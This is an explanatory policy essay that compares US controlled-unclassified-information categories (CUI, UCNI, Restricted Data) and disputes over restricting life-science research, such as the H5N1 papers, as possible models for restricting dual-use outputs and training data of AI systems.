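# Sensitive-but-unclassified information categories as models for restricting dual-use AI outputs

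## The categories between open and classified information

Sensitive but unclassified information is material that the United States government does not classify as a national security secret but still withholds from the public, such as guard schedules at nuclear sites or a military supplier's engineering drawings. Congress and successive presidents have built systems for handling it over several decades. Some researchers and officials now see those systems as templates for restricting what artificial intelligence (AI) models learn and produce, because a capable model can supply dual-use information, which has both ordinary and harmful uses. For example, a laboratory method that helps a vaccine maker may also help someone who wants to spread a disease. Classifying such information would shut out most of the scientists who need it, but publishing it freely could help people who would misuse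 it.

The existing categories differ in who decides what information belongs in them, whose information they cover, who may see it, and what the penalty is for leaking it. Whether a category suits AI depends on these details.

### Classification and its gaps

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a branch of the National Archives, supervises classification, the government's formal system for protecting secrets. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes the three levels of classification. An official marks information Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. Only the President, the Vice President and officials who hold the power by designation or delegation can classify information for the first time; 19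 agencies reported 1,661 delegations in fiscal 2024. Many more people apply an earlier classification decision to a new document when they quote or summarise a secret one. To read classified information, a person must have a security clearance and need that particular information.

Classification is cumbersome and prone to error. When ISOO's inspectors checked 161 classified documents that year, they found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent. Classification also doesn't suit some sensitive information. The fire crew that would respond to an attack on a nuclear plant may hold no clearance, and much of what the crew needs to know would not meet the legal test for classification anyway. In 1982, Congress recognised that "operational or legal reasons" prevented officials from classifying some sensitive facts about nuclear defence work, as the Department of Energy recounts in the Federal Register's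 *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008).

### "Sensitive but unclassified"

The Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" Information and Other Controls* (2006) traces how agencies came to fill such gaps with their own labels. Agencies used the phrase "sensitive but unclassified" (SBU) before September 11, 2001, although no statute defined it, and more of them adopted it or a variant after the attacks. Some borrowed a definition of "sensitive" from the Computer Security Act of 1987, until a 2002 law on federal information security made that definition moot by requiring agencies to grade all their information by risk. Agencies had no common test for applying a label or common rule for what it obliged a reader to do. Some argued that SBU status exempted a document from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets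 anyone request government records, but the label alone did not create an exemption.

Supporters of wider controls worried that terrorists could assemble harmless-looking public facts into a plan. They cited an estimate that adversaries get up to 80 percent of their intelligence from open sources. The figure is weak support for any particular label. The Congressional Research Service traces it to a question-and-answer page from a national laboratory, and a share of all intelligence gathered is a poor guide to how much harm an agency prevents by withholding one map of a reservoir. Opponents replied that first responders and citizens needed the same information, the citizens partly to hold officials and companies to account. Some scientists went further and argued that the government should classify research results that need restricting and leave the rest alone. That was already official policy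 for federally funded university research under a 1985 directive, NSDD-189. Bills in Congress targeted "pseudo-classification", and the reforms under discussion included letting fewer people apply labels, controlling the labels centrally, and allowing appeals.

President George W. Bush told agencies in December 2005 to standardise their procedures and send proposals for government-wide rules to the Director of National Intelligence. His second memorandum, in May 2008, introduced the name Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) for terrorism-related information that agencies shared with one another. President Obama replaced that memorandum on November 4, 2010 with Executive Order 13556, which extended CUI to the whole executive branch.

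### How CUI works

The detailed rules followed in 2016, as Part 2002 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), in the government's online edition of the code (eCFR), defines information as CUI if it meets two conditions. First, the government must create or possess it, or someone else must do so for the government. Second, a law, regulation or government-wide policy must require or permit agencies to protect it. The definition expressly excludes information that an outside body keeps in its own systems and that neither came from an agency nor was created or held for one.

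The requirement for legal authority is the main response to the old complaint of vagueness. An official cannot restrict a document just because it looks risky. The agency has to cite a specific authority, and an agency head's general discretion does not count. But a statute that only permits withholding qualifies, and saying that information "may" be released can be enough to permit withholding.

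ISOO keeps a public registry of every approved category, with the legal authority behind each. Agencies may use no other categories or markings, and the old SBU markings are void. Where the underlying law calls for protection but does not specify how, the information is CUI Basic and gets a uniform set of controls. Holders keep it in a controlled space or behind at least one physical barrier, and federal computer systems that carry it must meet at least the "moderate" standard for confidentiality. Where the law sets its own handling rules, the information is CUI Specified. Those rules apply, and the Basic controls cover anything they leave out. Specified controls are often stricter than Basic ones, but they may simply be different.

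Nobody needs a clearance to read CUI. Agencies should share it with any recipient whose access furthers a "lawful Government purpose", unless the underlying law or an approved limit on circulation prevents it. An official who still has significant doubt about adding such a limit after consulting agency policy should leave it off. Subject to that policy, anyone with authority to handle CUI may in principle decide that a document falls into a category. Far fewer officials can make original classification decisions, but derivative classifiers, who carry existing decisions over into new documents, are a fairer comparison, because a person who marks CUI applies a category that someone else has already approved. Officials may not use the marking to hide illegality or embarrassment, and marking something that does not qualify counts as misuse. A holder who thinks a marking is wrong can challenge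 it anonymously, but must keep protecting the document until the agency answers.

The CUI rule does not directly bind organizations outside the executive branch, such as companies, universities and state police forces. They take on its duties when they sign a contract, grant or information-sharing agreement that contains them. When these organizations keep CUI on their own computers, agencies generally have to apply the security requirements in NIST SP 800-171, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. If an agency must share CUI but cannot get an agreement, it can only tell the recipient that the government "strongly encourages" protecting it.

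Penalties are limited for the same reason, and CUI status alone carries none. An agency can discipline its own staff where it already has that power, but any further sanction must come from the law behind the particular category or from the contract. Under the eCFR text, officials answering a FOIA request must decide whether to release a document based on its content and the Act's exemptions, regardless of any CUI marking. Under the same text, an agency also may not cite FOIA as its authority for controlling information as CUI.

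On paper this fixes most of what critics disliked about SBU, but agencies have been very slow to put it into practice. They were supposed to have their CUI policies in place by the end of 2020, yet by the end of fiscal 2024 only half of the 82 agencies that ISOO tracks reported a finished policy, and 41 percent reported compliant computer systems. The National Archives, which runs the programme, expected to complete its own policy in January 2026, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave a date of December 2029. The White House caused part of the delay. In June 2022 the National Security Council staff opened a review that might have replaced the executive order. Many agencies slowed down to wait for it, but it had produced no new policy by the end of 2024.

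### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The executive order survived, and work in 2026 has focused on making agencies carry it out. In September, ISOO (2026) withdrew the lapsed deadlines and the guidance tied to the 2022 review, and set out what every agency programme must contain. Each contract that involves CUI must now come with specific guidance for the contractor, including which government-supplied information is CUI, how to recognise CUI in the contractor's own work, how to challenge a marking and what the penalties are. A notice issued the same day (ISOO, 2026) tightened the rules on waivers. Agencies must submit each waiver for review within 30 days of the circumstances that prompted it, and ISOO will post the waivers publicly.

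The programme had begun to address AI a few months earlier, as a way CUI might leak. In March, ISOO (2026) barred agency staff from entering CUI or classified information into any AI system that connects to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to other environments that do not meet the standards for protecting that information. The notice does not apply to what a private company's model writes for a private customer.

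The larger change, if it takes effect, concerns contractors. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for government purchasing, has never had a uniform CUI clause, so the Defense Department wrote its own and civilian agencies improvised. *The FAR Overhaul's CUI Rule Heads to Formal Rulemaking* (Lee, 2026) describes the proposal that the FAR Council published on June 23, 2026. A contracting officer would fill in a standard form that names the categories of CUI involved, where the information will reside and how to protect it. The contractor would have 72 hours from discovery to report an incident. A January 2025 draft allowed only 8 hours, covered suspected incidents too, and warned that a contractor at fault might have to pay the government's response costs. The new version drops all three provisions. Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting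 Framework* (2026) notes that these duties would now extend to civilian agencies' contractors. It also reports that the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has paused CMMC, its scheme for certifying contractors' cybersecurity.

### Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information

Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) now falls under the Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) programme, but it is much older than the programme and has its own statute, which provides for fines and prosecution. Congress created UCNI in 1982, out of concern about terrorism against nuclear weapons facilities, by adding section 148 to the Atomic Energy Act. Section 147, from 1980, already protected similar "Safeguards Information" about commercial nuclear plants.

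The Federal Register text of 2008 sets five conditions, and information must meet all of them. It must be government information, which means any fact or concept that the government owns, controls, or produced or had others produce for it. It must concern atomic energy defence programmes. It must fall within one of three subjects, a list that FindLaw's *Subject areas eligible to be Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* shows unchanged in January 2025:

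- the design of nuclear production or utilization facilities, two terms that the rule narrows to specified types of equipment;
- security measures that protect those facilities, or nuclear material inside them or in transit;
- the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons or components that the government once classified as Restricted Data.

The fourth condition is the "adverse effect test". The Secretary of Energy must reasonably expect that unauthorised dissemination would have a significant adverse effect on public health and safety or on the common defence and security. The release must have this effect by significantly increasing the likelihood that someone will illegally produce a nuclear weapon, or will steal, divert or sabotage nuclear material, equipment or facilities. This test is far tighter than "sensitive" because it specifies the harms and requires a link from the disclosure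 to one of them. Finally, the information must not be exempt. The exemptions include basic scientific information, defined as the product of research aimed at fundamental knowledge rather than practical application, and personal health data such as radiation exposure records.

The Secretary's decisions about what qualifies go into written guidance, which trained staff called Reviewing Officials apply to documents. The department tests these officials and appoints them for up to three years. Anyone who writes or holds a document that may contain UCNI must send it to one of them before finalising it, filing it or sending it outside the organisation. The official first checks whether the document is already public. If a reader can find it in a library, in the open literature or online with ordinary search methods, the official cannot control it, though the same fact can still be controlled in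 another document that has not circulated. When a commenter on the proposed rule worried that a determined criminal could get a librarian to dig out an old report, the department answered that a report anyone can find at the library, with or without help, is public. If the document is not public and contains UCNI, the official has it marked with a warning of civil and criminal penalties, the official's name, and the guidance that supports the decision.

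Routine access to the information is for people who need it for official duties or other government-authorised activities and who belong to an eligible group: government employees at every level, contractors, emergency responders, members of Congress and several others. Non-citizens can also qualify, but fewer groups are eligible. People with routine access may pass the information to others who meet the same conditions. Anyone else can apply for limited access by writing to a senior official at the department with a description of the information, their purpose, and personal details including birthplace and citizenship. The official weighs how sensitive the information is and how likely the applicant is to use it illegally or spread it. Successful applicants may not share the information with anyone.

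A person can break these rules negligently or on purpose. The 2008 rule allows a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each violation. The accused can demand a hearing before an administrative law judge, where the department must show that the violation more likely than not occurred. The Secretary can also refer a case to the Attorney General for criminal prosecution. A statute authorizes these penalties, so they can apply even if the offender never signed a contract.

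### Restricted Data

UCNI is easy to confuse with Restricted Data, the nuclear secrets classified by the Atomic Energy Act. Restricted Data is "born classified", a phrase the Congressional Research Service uses for some research under the original Act of 1946. It is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government has released it, whereas ordinary secrets become classified when an official decides to classify them. The Act's definition covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and does not require that the government own or commission the data.

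On that reading, a physicist who worked out a weapon design at home would possess classified information as soon as they wrote it down. The government made this argument in 1979, when it persuaded a federal court in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, and no appeals court ever ruled on how far the power extends. The case is an American precedent for restricting privately produced technical information because of its subject alone, but it comes from classification rather than the milder categories, and its legal basis is uncertain.

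### Three documents under the rules

The first example is a guard plan for a government plant that makes material for nuclear weapons. A Reviewing Official would mark it UCNI. The government owns the plan, the plant belongs to an atomic energy defence programme, and site security is one of the three subjects UCNI covers. A thief or saboteur could use the plan, no exemption applies, and no library has a copy. The local police chief could get routine access to it, while a journalist would have to apply for limited access and would probably fail. A similar plan for a commercial power station would be Safeguards Information instead. Because the Energy Department does not count storage sites as production or utilization facilities, a plan for a building that only stores nuclear material would seem to need protection under another category.

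The second document is a defence contractor's drawing of an aircraft part. It has nothing to do with nuclear programmes, so it is not UCNI. The firm made the drawing for the government, which satisfies the first half of the CUI definition. The second half requires the drawing to fit a category in the registry. Export controls, which require a licence to send listed technology abroad, are a likely source of one. If the drawing qualifies, the contract specifies how the firm must store it and whom to notify after a breach. Suppose the same engineer then draws an equally revealing part for the firm's own commercial product, at the firm's expense, and saves it on the firm's server. However useful a foreign air force might find that drawing, it is not CUI, because the firm neither received it from an agency nor made it for one.

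The third is a university biologist's finding, from an ordinary federal research grant, about how a virus spreads between animals. It does not meet the UCNI conditions, and even a nuclear physics result would normally be exempt as basic scientific information. CUI is a closer call, because federal money paid for the work and the rule lists grants among the agreements that can carry CUI duties. But an ordinary grant pays the university to do and publish its own research, so the biologist did not produce the finding on an agency's behalf. The finding is also stored on the university's computers, and usually no law or government-wide policy calls for its control. If the biologist sends the agency a copy, the agency possesses the information but still needs legal authority to mark that copy, and the university's original stays outside the definition. None of this depends on how dangerous the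 finding is. A private AI developer's training data and its model's answers to the public are in much the same position, unless the developer is working for the government or with information the government supplied.

An agency can, however, give the university CUI to work with or include a clause in the grant agreement that controls the results. Results can also be classified. Under the National Science Foundation's grant terms, as the Congressional Research Service described them in 2006, a researcher who believed a result needed classifying had to submit it to an agency with the power to classify it, then guard it as a secret for up to 30 days while the agency decided.

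## Attempts to restrict unclassified life-science research

Ordinary university research falls outside CUI partly because federal policy since 1985 has allowed agencies only to leave the results open or classify them. Scientists and officials have argued ever since about whether dangerous biology needs an intermediate level of restriction. In 2011 the government tried to create one for two papers on bird flu, but gave up within months.

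### The Corson report and NSDD-189

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting militarily useful research from US universities. The National Research Council appointed a committee, chaired by Dale Corson, to study the problem. The Corson report of 1982 concluded that for most university research, the benefits of complete openness outweighed any near-term military gain to the Soviets. It favoured "security by accomplishment", the idea that a country stays ahead by doing better science and that secrecy slows this progress.

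The committee did accept restrictions short of classification in a small "gray area." The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) lists the four conditions. The research had to have military or dual uses, the technology had to be moving quickly from basic science to application, publication had to give adversaries a short-term military benefit, and only the United States and friendly countries could already have the information. The committee did not explicitly consider biology. Its example was work on integrated circuits, where campus research led directly to manufacturing with possible military uses, and it suggested that researchers might limit circulation voluntarily.

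Three years later, President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) adopted the committee's preference for openness but left out the gray area. The directive covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary or industrial work. Agencies may not restrict the conduct or reporting of federally funded fundamental research unless they classify it or a statute provides otherwise. Congress could therefore create a protected category for biology, much as it created UCNI, without changing the directive. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, reaffirmed NSDD-189 after September 11, and Ashton Carter did so at the Defense Department in 2010.

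Classification poorly suits most biology. Under the current executive order, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. Special powers cover nuclear weapons data and patent applications. Most agencies that fund life-science research do not support classified projects, and some universities refuse them. A worrying result from a university laboratory is therefore nearly always unclassified.

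### The dispute after 2001

The anthrax letters that followed the September 11 attacks turned attention to biology. Australian scientists studying rodent fertility had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that could infect vaccinated mice, and people feared that someone might do the same with smallpox. In March 2002 the White House chief of staff, Andrew Card, told agencies to protect "sensitive but unclassified" information related to homeland security, but did not define the phrase. That month the Defense Department drafted a regulation extending information controls to basic and applied research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (2006). Nextgov's *'Sensitive' classification still a sensitive issue* (2002) reported that by the summer the White House budget office was considering a formal policy on withholding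 sensitive information.

The heads of the National Academy of Sciences and its sister bodies for engineering and medicine objected in a joint statement that October. Secrecy News' *National Academy Opposes "Sensitive But Unclassified" Category* (2002) quotes their call for "high fences around narrow areas". They opposed any "vague and poorly defined categories" beyond those areas, arguing that such categories "inevitably" stifle scientific creativity and weaken national security. This is a good objection to an undefined label, but it has less force against a category with a tight legal test, such as UCNI.

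Some authors themselves asked the American Society for Microbiology, which publishes many of the field's journals, to let them leave information out of their papers. The society refused. Its former president Ronald Atlas testified that science depends on other laboratories being able to reproduce a result. The society did, however, set up a special review for sensitive manuscripts, and in 2003 its editors asked for changes to some passages in a paper on botulinum toxin.

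Meanwhile, agencies were writing restrictions into individual contracts. Two university associations found 103 clauses limiting publication in agreements agencies had offered to 20 universities over six months. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology turned down contracts that required government review before publication. The White House science adviser, John Marburger, replied that the Defense Department's use of such clauses was consistent with earlier policy.

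The National Research Council's next major study, the Fink report of 2004, recommended keeping NSDD-189. It identified seven kinds of experiment that could raise security concerns and proposed that a committee at each institution review them before the work began. The report questioned whether secrecy in one country could achieve much, because the techniques, materials and expertise were already spread around the world. Biology also has no history of secrecy comparable to that of nuclear physics, and its equipment is cheap. Before the United States entered the Second World War, physicists who feared helping a German bomb project stopped publishing on fission, and a committee then persuaded journals to hold such papers back. The government later controlled the field through the Atomic Energy Act.

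After the Fink report, the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board defined "dual-use research of concern" (DURC) as the small part of life-science research that others could directly misapply to cause harm. It could only advise, and journals remained free to publish what they liked. In 2003, 32 journal editors had promised to weigh security risks, but their judgement could differ from the government's. For example, the National Academy of Sciences' journal published a study of how terrorists might contaminate the milk supply. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), regretted the decision and said HHS would have to deal with the consequences if the Academy was wrong.

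### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely passes between people, but by February 2013 it had killed 364 of the 615 people whose infections the World Health Organization had confirmed. In 2011 two groups funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported altered strains that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted his paper to the British journal *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his to the American journal *Science*. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) notes that NIH did not know the results were dual-use until the authors submitted them.

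The government asked the NSABB to review both manuscripts. In late 2011 the board unanimously recommended, for the first time in its history, that journals publish a study's conclusions but remove the details that would let someone repeat the work. It also urged the government to find a secure way to give the full details to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need. HHS, which oversees NIH and the board, accepted the advice. The editors agreed to consider redaction, but only if the relevant researchers and flu-monitoring laboratories could get the complete papers.

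The WHO convened a group of public health and influenza experts in February 2012, and they recommended full publication. They saw no practical way to limit access and thought knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing details anyway. Some critics said the group included so many influenza virologists that the outcome was settled in advance. That is a fair concern about how the group weighed risks and benefits, but its practical objections to limiting access don't depend on who raised them.

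When the NSABB met again in late March, it had revised manuscripts, new epidemiological findings and a classified briefing. One of the authors had also clarified that the altered virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. Officials told the board that they were still looking for a way to control access. The NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) reports that members voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision. One dissenter complained to NIH that a flawed process had produced a flawed decision.

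It is hard to say how much the lack of a controlled-access system influenced the vote, because the board did not rank its reasons and the new evidence had made the papers look less dangerous. But HHS eventually rejected controlled access as infeasible for these two papers, so the compromise the board had first proposed was never available. Both journals published the papers. In April 2012 the government revised the NSABB's charter and removed its power to review specific experiments.

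### Why controlled access failed

Limiting the full papers to selected readers would have required someone to hold them. Journals exist to distribute information and may have no means of restricting access to it. A federal agency that held the details would have to release them on request under the Freedom of Information Act, unless it had classified them or another exemption applied. NIH's lawyers had also advised that the NSABB had no authority to redact manuscripts. The government could ask the authors and editors to withhold material but could not compel them.

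Deciding who could read the restricted research was no easier. A flu-monitoring laboratory has an obvious claim to access, but a young researcher who wants to enter the field next year has one too, and someone has to assess both. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the government already vets scientists who want to handle certain dangerous pathogens, and thought a similar scheme for information might work with enough money. Some scientists and universities might refuse to take part if they considered the scheme arbitrary.

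Many of the people with the strongest claim to the results were abroad, as was Fouchier. Under a 2011 WHO framework, countries that supply flu samples are supposed to share in the benefits of research on them. Indonesia had already complained that it got too little in return. The WHO feared that if Washington restricted the results, countries might stop sending samples, leaving the world less prepared for a natural pandemic. The Dutch government also used its own export controls to oversee the release of Fouchier's results.

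Another weakness was that information could spread outside the restricted manuscript. Scientists discuss their work at conferences and in seminars long before they publish, so restricting a finished manuscript may come too late. An approved reader might also build on the withheld details in a new paper, and somebody would have to decide whether to restrict that one too. Nobody had settled what penalty would apply to a reader who passed the details on.

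Requiring government review before publication can also restrict who may work in a laboratory, because the research may lose its exemption from export controls. American rules exempt fundamental research from licensing unless the government must review it for security before publication. (Reviews to protect patents or proprietary information do not remove the exemption.) For example, a foreign doctoral student working on a listed pathogen under an ordinary grant normally needs no licence to see the laboratory's technical data. If the funding agency adds a security review to the grant, showing the student the same data may become a "deemed export", a release of controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States. The university may then need a licence or have to take the student off the project, and violations can lead to fines or prison.

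### When to restrict communication

Later in 2012 the NSABB set out four attributes of H5N1 research that may call for restricted communication:

- The research produces strains that spread more easily, cause worse disease or have comparable properties, and so could do substantial harm to populations of humans or other animals.
- The harm could occur in the near term.
- Vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures are unavailable, limited or vulnerable.
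- Someone could misuse the results with little or no further information, using expertise and materials that are easy to obtain.

Unlike Corson's conditions, these need not all apply, and a grave enough harm could outweigh doubts about the rest. The NSABB expected institutions to make most of these decisions, guided by principles that scientists had discussed internationally. It admitted that terms such as "near-term" and "substantial harm" require judgement. Its own 12–6 split shows how much experts can disagree about the same papers.

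The government had already issued a DURC policy in March 2012, in the same week as the second vote. It covered seven types of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. Funding agencies had to look for such projects and agree with the researchers on a plan to reduce the risks, which could include asking for voluntary redaction. NIH checked 785 projects and designated 10 as DURC, seven of them on influenza. By June 2017, no agency had reported using voluntary redaction in any of these plans. The policy may have steered researchers away from results that needed redacting, but agencies may also have been unwilling to ask for redaction.

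### The case for temporary management

Michael Imperiale and David Relman, two microbiologists who had served on the NSABB, wrote *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research* (2017) for the National Academies. They argued that the choice between open publication and classification no longer suited biology. NSDD-189 protects research that scientists "ordinarily" publish, and Imperiale and Relman read that word as describing a custom, which can change. Universities now commercialise much of their research and already hold back data to secure patents. The two also thought classification was impractical for work that begins in open, international laboratories.

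The National Academies reported that the two authors found CUI inadequate as a middle ground because it was unclear who would authorise the controls and who would manage them. Their own paper is less critical. It says that some CUI practices "may be helpful and relevant", without specifying which, and lists the issues that need more work: standard procedures, who would manage the controls, flexibility and review, export control, and the Freedom of Information Act. The doubt about authority is well founded, because CUI has to rest on existing legal authority and none covered the H5N1 details. To restrict gray-area research, the government would have to revise NSDD-189 or Congress would have to pass a statute.

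The proposal shares CUI's basic idea of giving unclassified information to people with a legitimate purpose, but differs on nearly everything else. A group of scientists, security specialists, policy experts and members of the public would decide what to restrict and who could see it. Scientific societies might hold the information, since researchers and other countries might not trust a government to do so. Officials responsible for health and security would have access, as would scientists who could use the findings to reduce the risk. In his presentation to the National Academies, Relman said the system should also cover privately funded research.

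The restrictions would also be temporary. Relman expected any attempt to completely prevent circulation to fail. The aim was to slow most people's access while specialists worked on the danger, for example by developing a countermeasure, and then to release everything. This answers the objection that information always leaks, because a delay can be useful even if the information eventually gets out. But the delay is useful only if someone uses the time well. Imperiale and Relman set no time limit, and if a vaccine took ten years, a temporary restriction would look much like a permanent one.

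They also answered critics who said that nobody had yet misused the alarming papers already in print. They wrote that this was like arguing in 2000 that hijackers would never fly an airliner into a building because none had. The comparison shows that the absence of past misuse proves little about the future, but not that withholding a paper would stop an attacker.

The editors of *Nature* decided in 2012 that, as a general policy, they would not redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. The journal's Philip Campbell told the National Academies in 2016 that redaction disables peer review and later research. He also doubted that a university or public health laboratory could keep the details confidential. The editors sought technical assessments of six dual-use papers in 2015 and 2016 and did not reject any of them on grounds of risk. The editors of *Science*, by contrast,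 supported an international system for sharing unpublishable details with people who needed them.

Open publication can also reveal that a frightening paper is less useful to an attacker than it seemed. The National Academies recorded this argument about the mousepox work and a botulinum paper. In both cases, the argument went, technical information that emerged later suggested that the work was harder to misuse than people had feared, and that information would not have emerged without a wide expert readership. A restricted group of specialists might have found the same problems, but it would have had fewer chances to notice them. The argument applies only when the alarming paper is wrong or incomplete, because a wider readership for a correct paper increases the danger.

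### Policy since May 2025

A 2024 policy would have combined the DURC rules with those for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after that deadline.

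The new policy mainly controls which experiments the government will fund. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", defined as research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could have significant negative consequences for society. The seven ways closely follow the experiment types in the 2012 policy, but the new policy drops the earlier list of 15 agents, so any pathogen can qualify. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals meet the definition. If a project might meet it, a single national body of officials and outside experts reviews the project before an agency can fund it. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures.

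The policy's rules on information are looser. Harmful consequences can include an "information hazard". Agencies can make limits on communication a condition of funding, which might raise the export problem again. Institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, while journals "could consider" giving risky manuscripts a stricter review. The policy creates no protected category for results and no system for sharing them with selected readers. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will confuse researchers about what the government will fund. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to institutions. Under the executive order, federally funded research that might qualify as dangerous remains suspended until the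 guidance and the review body are in place.

Scientists may use federal money for purely computational research, including developing biological models and software and even designing novel forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The funding rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make a computer-designed agent in the laboratory, if the agent would meet the gain-of-function definition. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the administration chose monitoring over a funding ban for AI. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to follow developments where AI and biology meet.

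## Tiered access to biological data, model outputs and capability findings

The July 2026 policy creates no system for sharing dangerous results with selected readers, but researchers and companies outside government have designed several. Some would restrict training data, others model outputs, and others findings about what models can do. Like CUI, these schemes would give unclassified information to people with a legitimate reason to have it, but their designers borrowed mostly from other fields, including medical privacy, laboratory biosafety and DNA manufacturers' customer checks.

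### Training data

A developer can weaken a biological model in a dangerous area by leaving some data out of its training. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. ESM3, a protein-design model, did noticeably worse on tests about viruses when trained without viral proteins. The developers of Evo 2, which works with DNA, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the model did poorly at predicting the fitness of human viruses.

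Some of the same researchers showed that an outsider can partly undo the omission. They trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human viruses, and it became better at predicting unseen viral sequences and identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that 110 viruses were added and call the resulting ability modest. They conclude that filtering by the developer alone is not enough. The experiment also supports controlling the data itself, because the retraining required the sequences.

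Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which rank data by how much it would help a model learn dangerous abilities. They are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

| Level | Data, in general terms | Access | Added technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open to anyone | None required |
| BDL-1 | Basic genetic and structural data on viruses of complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
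| BDL-2 | Data on traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users with an accredited identity | Hardware keys, watermarks in the data |
| BDL-3 | Data on how human viruses spread and cause disease | Users with an approved purpose | A secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the natural virus | Users who pass screening in advance | Stricter tracking and facial recognition |

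At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", bringing their code to the data and taking away only results that had passed a risk check. OpenSAFELY in England already handles health records this way. The environment would also stop scientists from exporting the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of any model trained on highly hazardous data. Existing health systems have not had to support large AI training runs, so this would need far more computing power in secure systems, and the authors want Congress to help pay for it. Some other controls are not ready either. For example, watermarks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data.

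The paper's framework ranks measurements of what a virus does above genetic sequences, because a sequence is a poor guide to what happens in a living body. But the paper questions this assumption, since several existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. It acknowledges that the framework would need revision if large models can learn the dangerous properties that way. A revision might not help much, because the framework covers only newly created data and public databases already hold many viral sequences.

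### The Pathogen Data Board

CUI and UCNI cover information with some tie to the government, whereas the data levels would apply to every scientist, including those at private companies. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules. If Congress is slow, they say, the National Institutes of Health could issue a first version, but they consider this second best, partly because the agency's biosafety rules apply only to institutions that take its grants.

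The lead scientist would classify the data before collecting any. A committee at the institution or in the region would then review the decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The deadline and the right to appeal are meant to address complaints about the committees that control access to human genetic data at the National Institutes of Health. Those committees can take months, some of their decisions look arbitrary to applicants, and appealing is difficult or impossible. The proposal would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a major outbreak, when fast sharing matters most. It does not specify a penalty for breaking the rules.

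The paper criticises earlier dual-use policies for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" an experiment would produce, which invites inconsistent answers, but its own definitions of the data levels use the same phrase. It expects the Board to replace the phrase with specific virus families, data types and quantities. Until that happens, the levels are closer to the old "sensitive" labels than to the tight legal test for UCNI.

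### Answers for verified users

Controls on new data do not affect models that already contain dangerous biological knowledge, but developers can still restrict those models' outputs. Most safety systems judge a request by its wording, which is a poor guide when a vaccine researcher and an attacker might both ask how antibodies recognise a virus.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes checking the user as well. The company that runs the model would work with experts to sort sensitive topics into categories and choose a check for each one. Basic biology would stay open to everyone. Some laboratory methods might require proof of identity, which costs less than $2 per user, and the riskiest topics might require a biosafety certificate. The system would categorize each answer as the model wrote it. A user without the right credential would get a refusal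 explaining which check would unlock the answer. In uncertain cases, the system might answer but keep a more detailed log.

This could reduce over-refusal, the refusal of harmless questions. If a company asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users lose nothing and some gain access. Asking for credentials on questions that models now answer freely would add a burden. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries. But the burden would be uneven, since a virologist might face the check on most working days and other users almost never.

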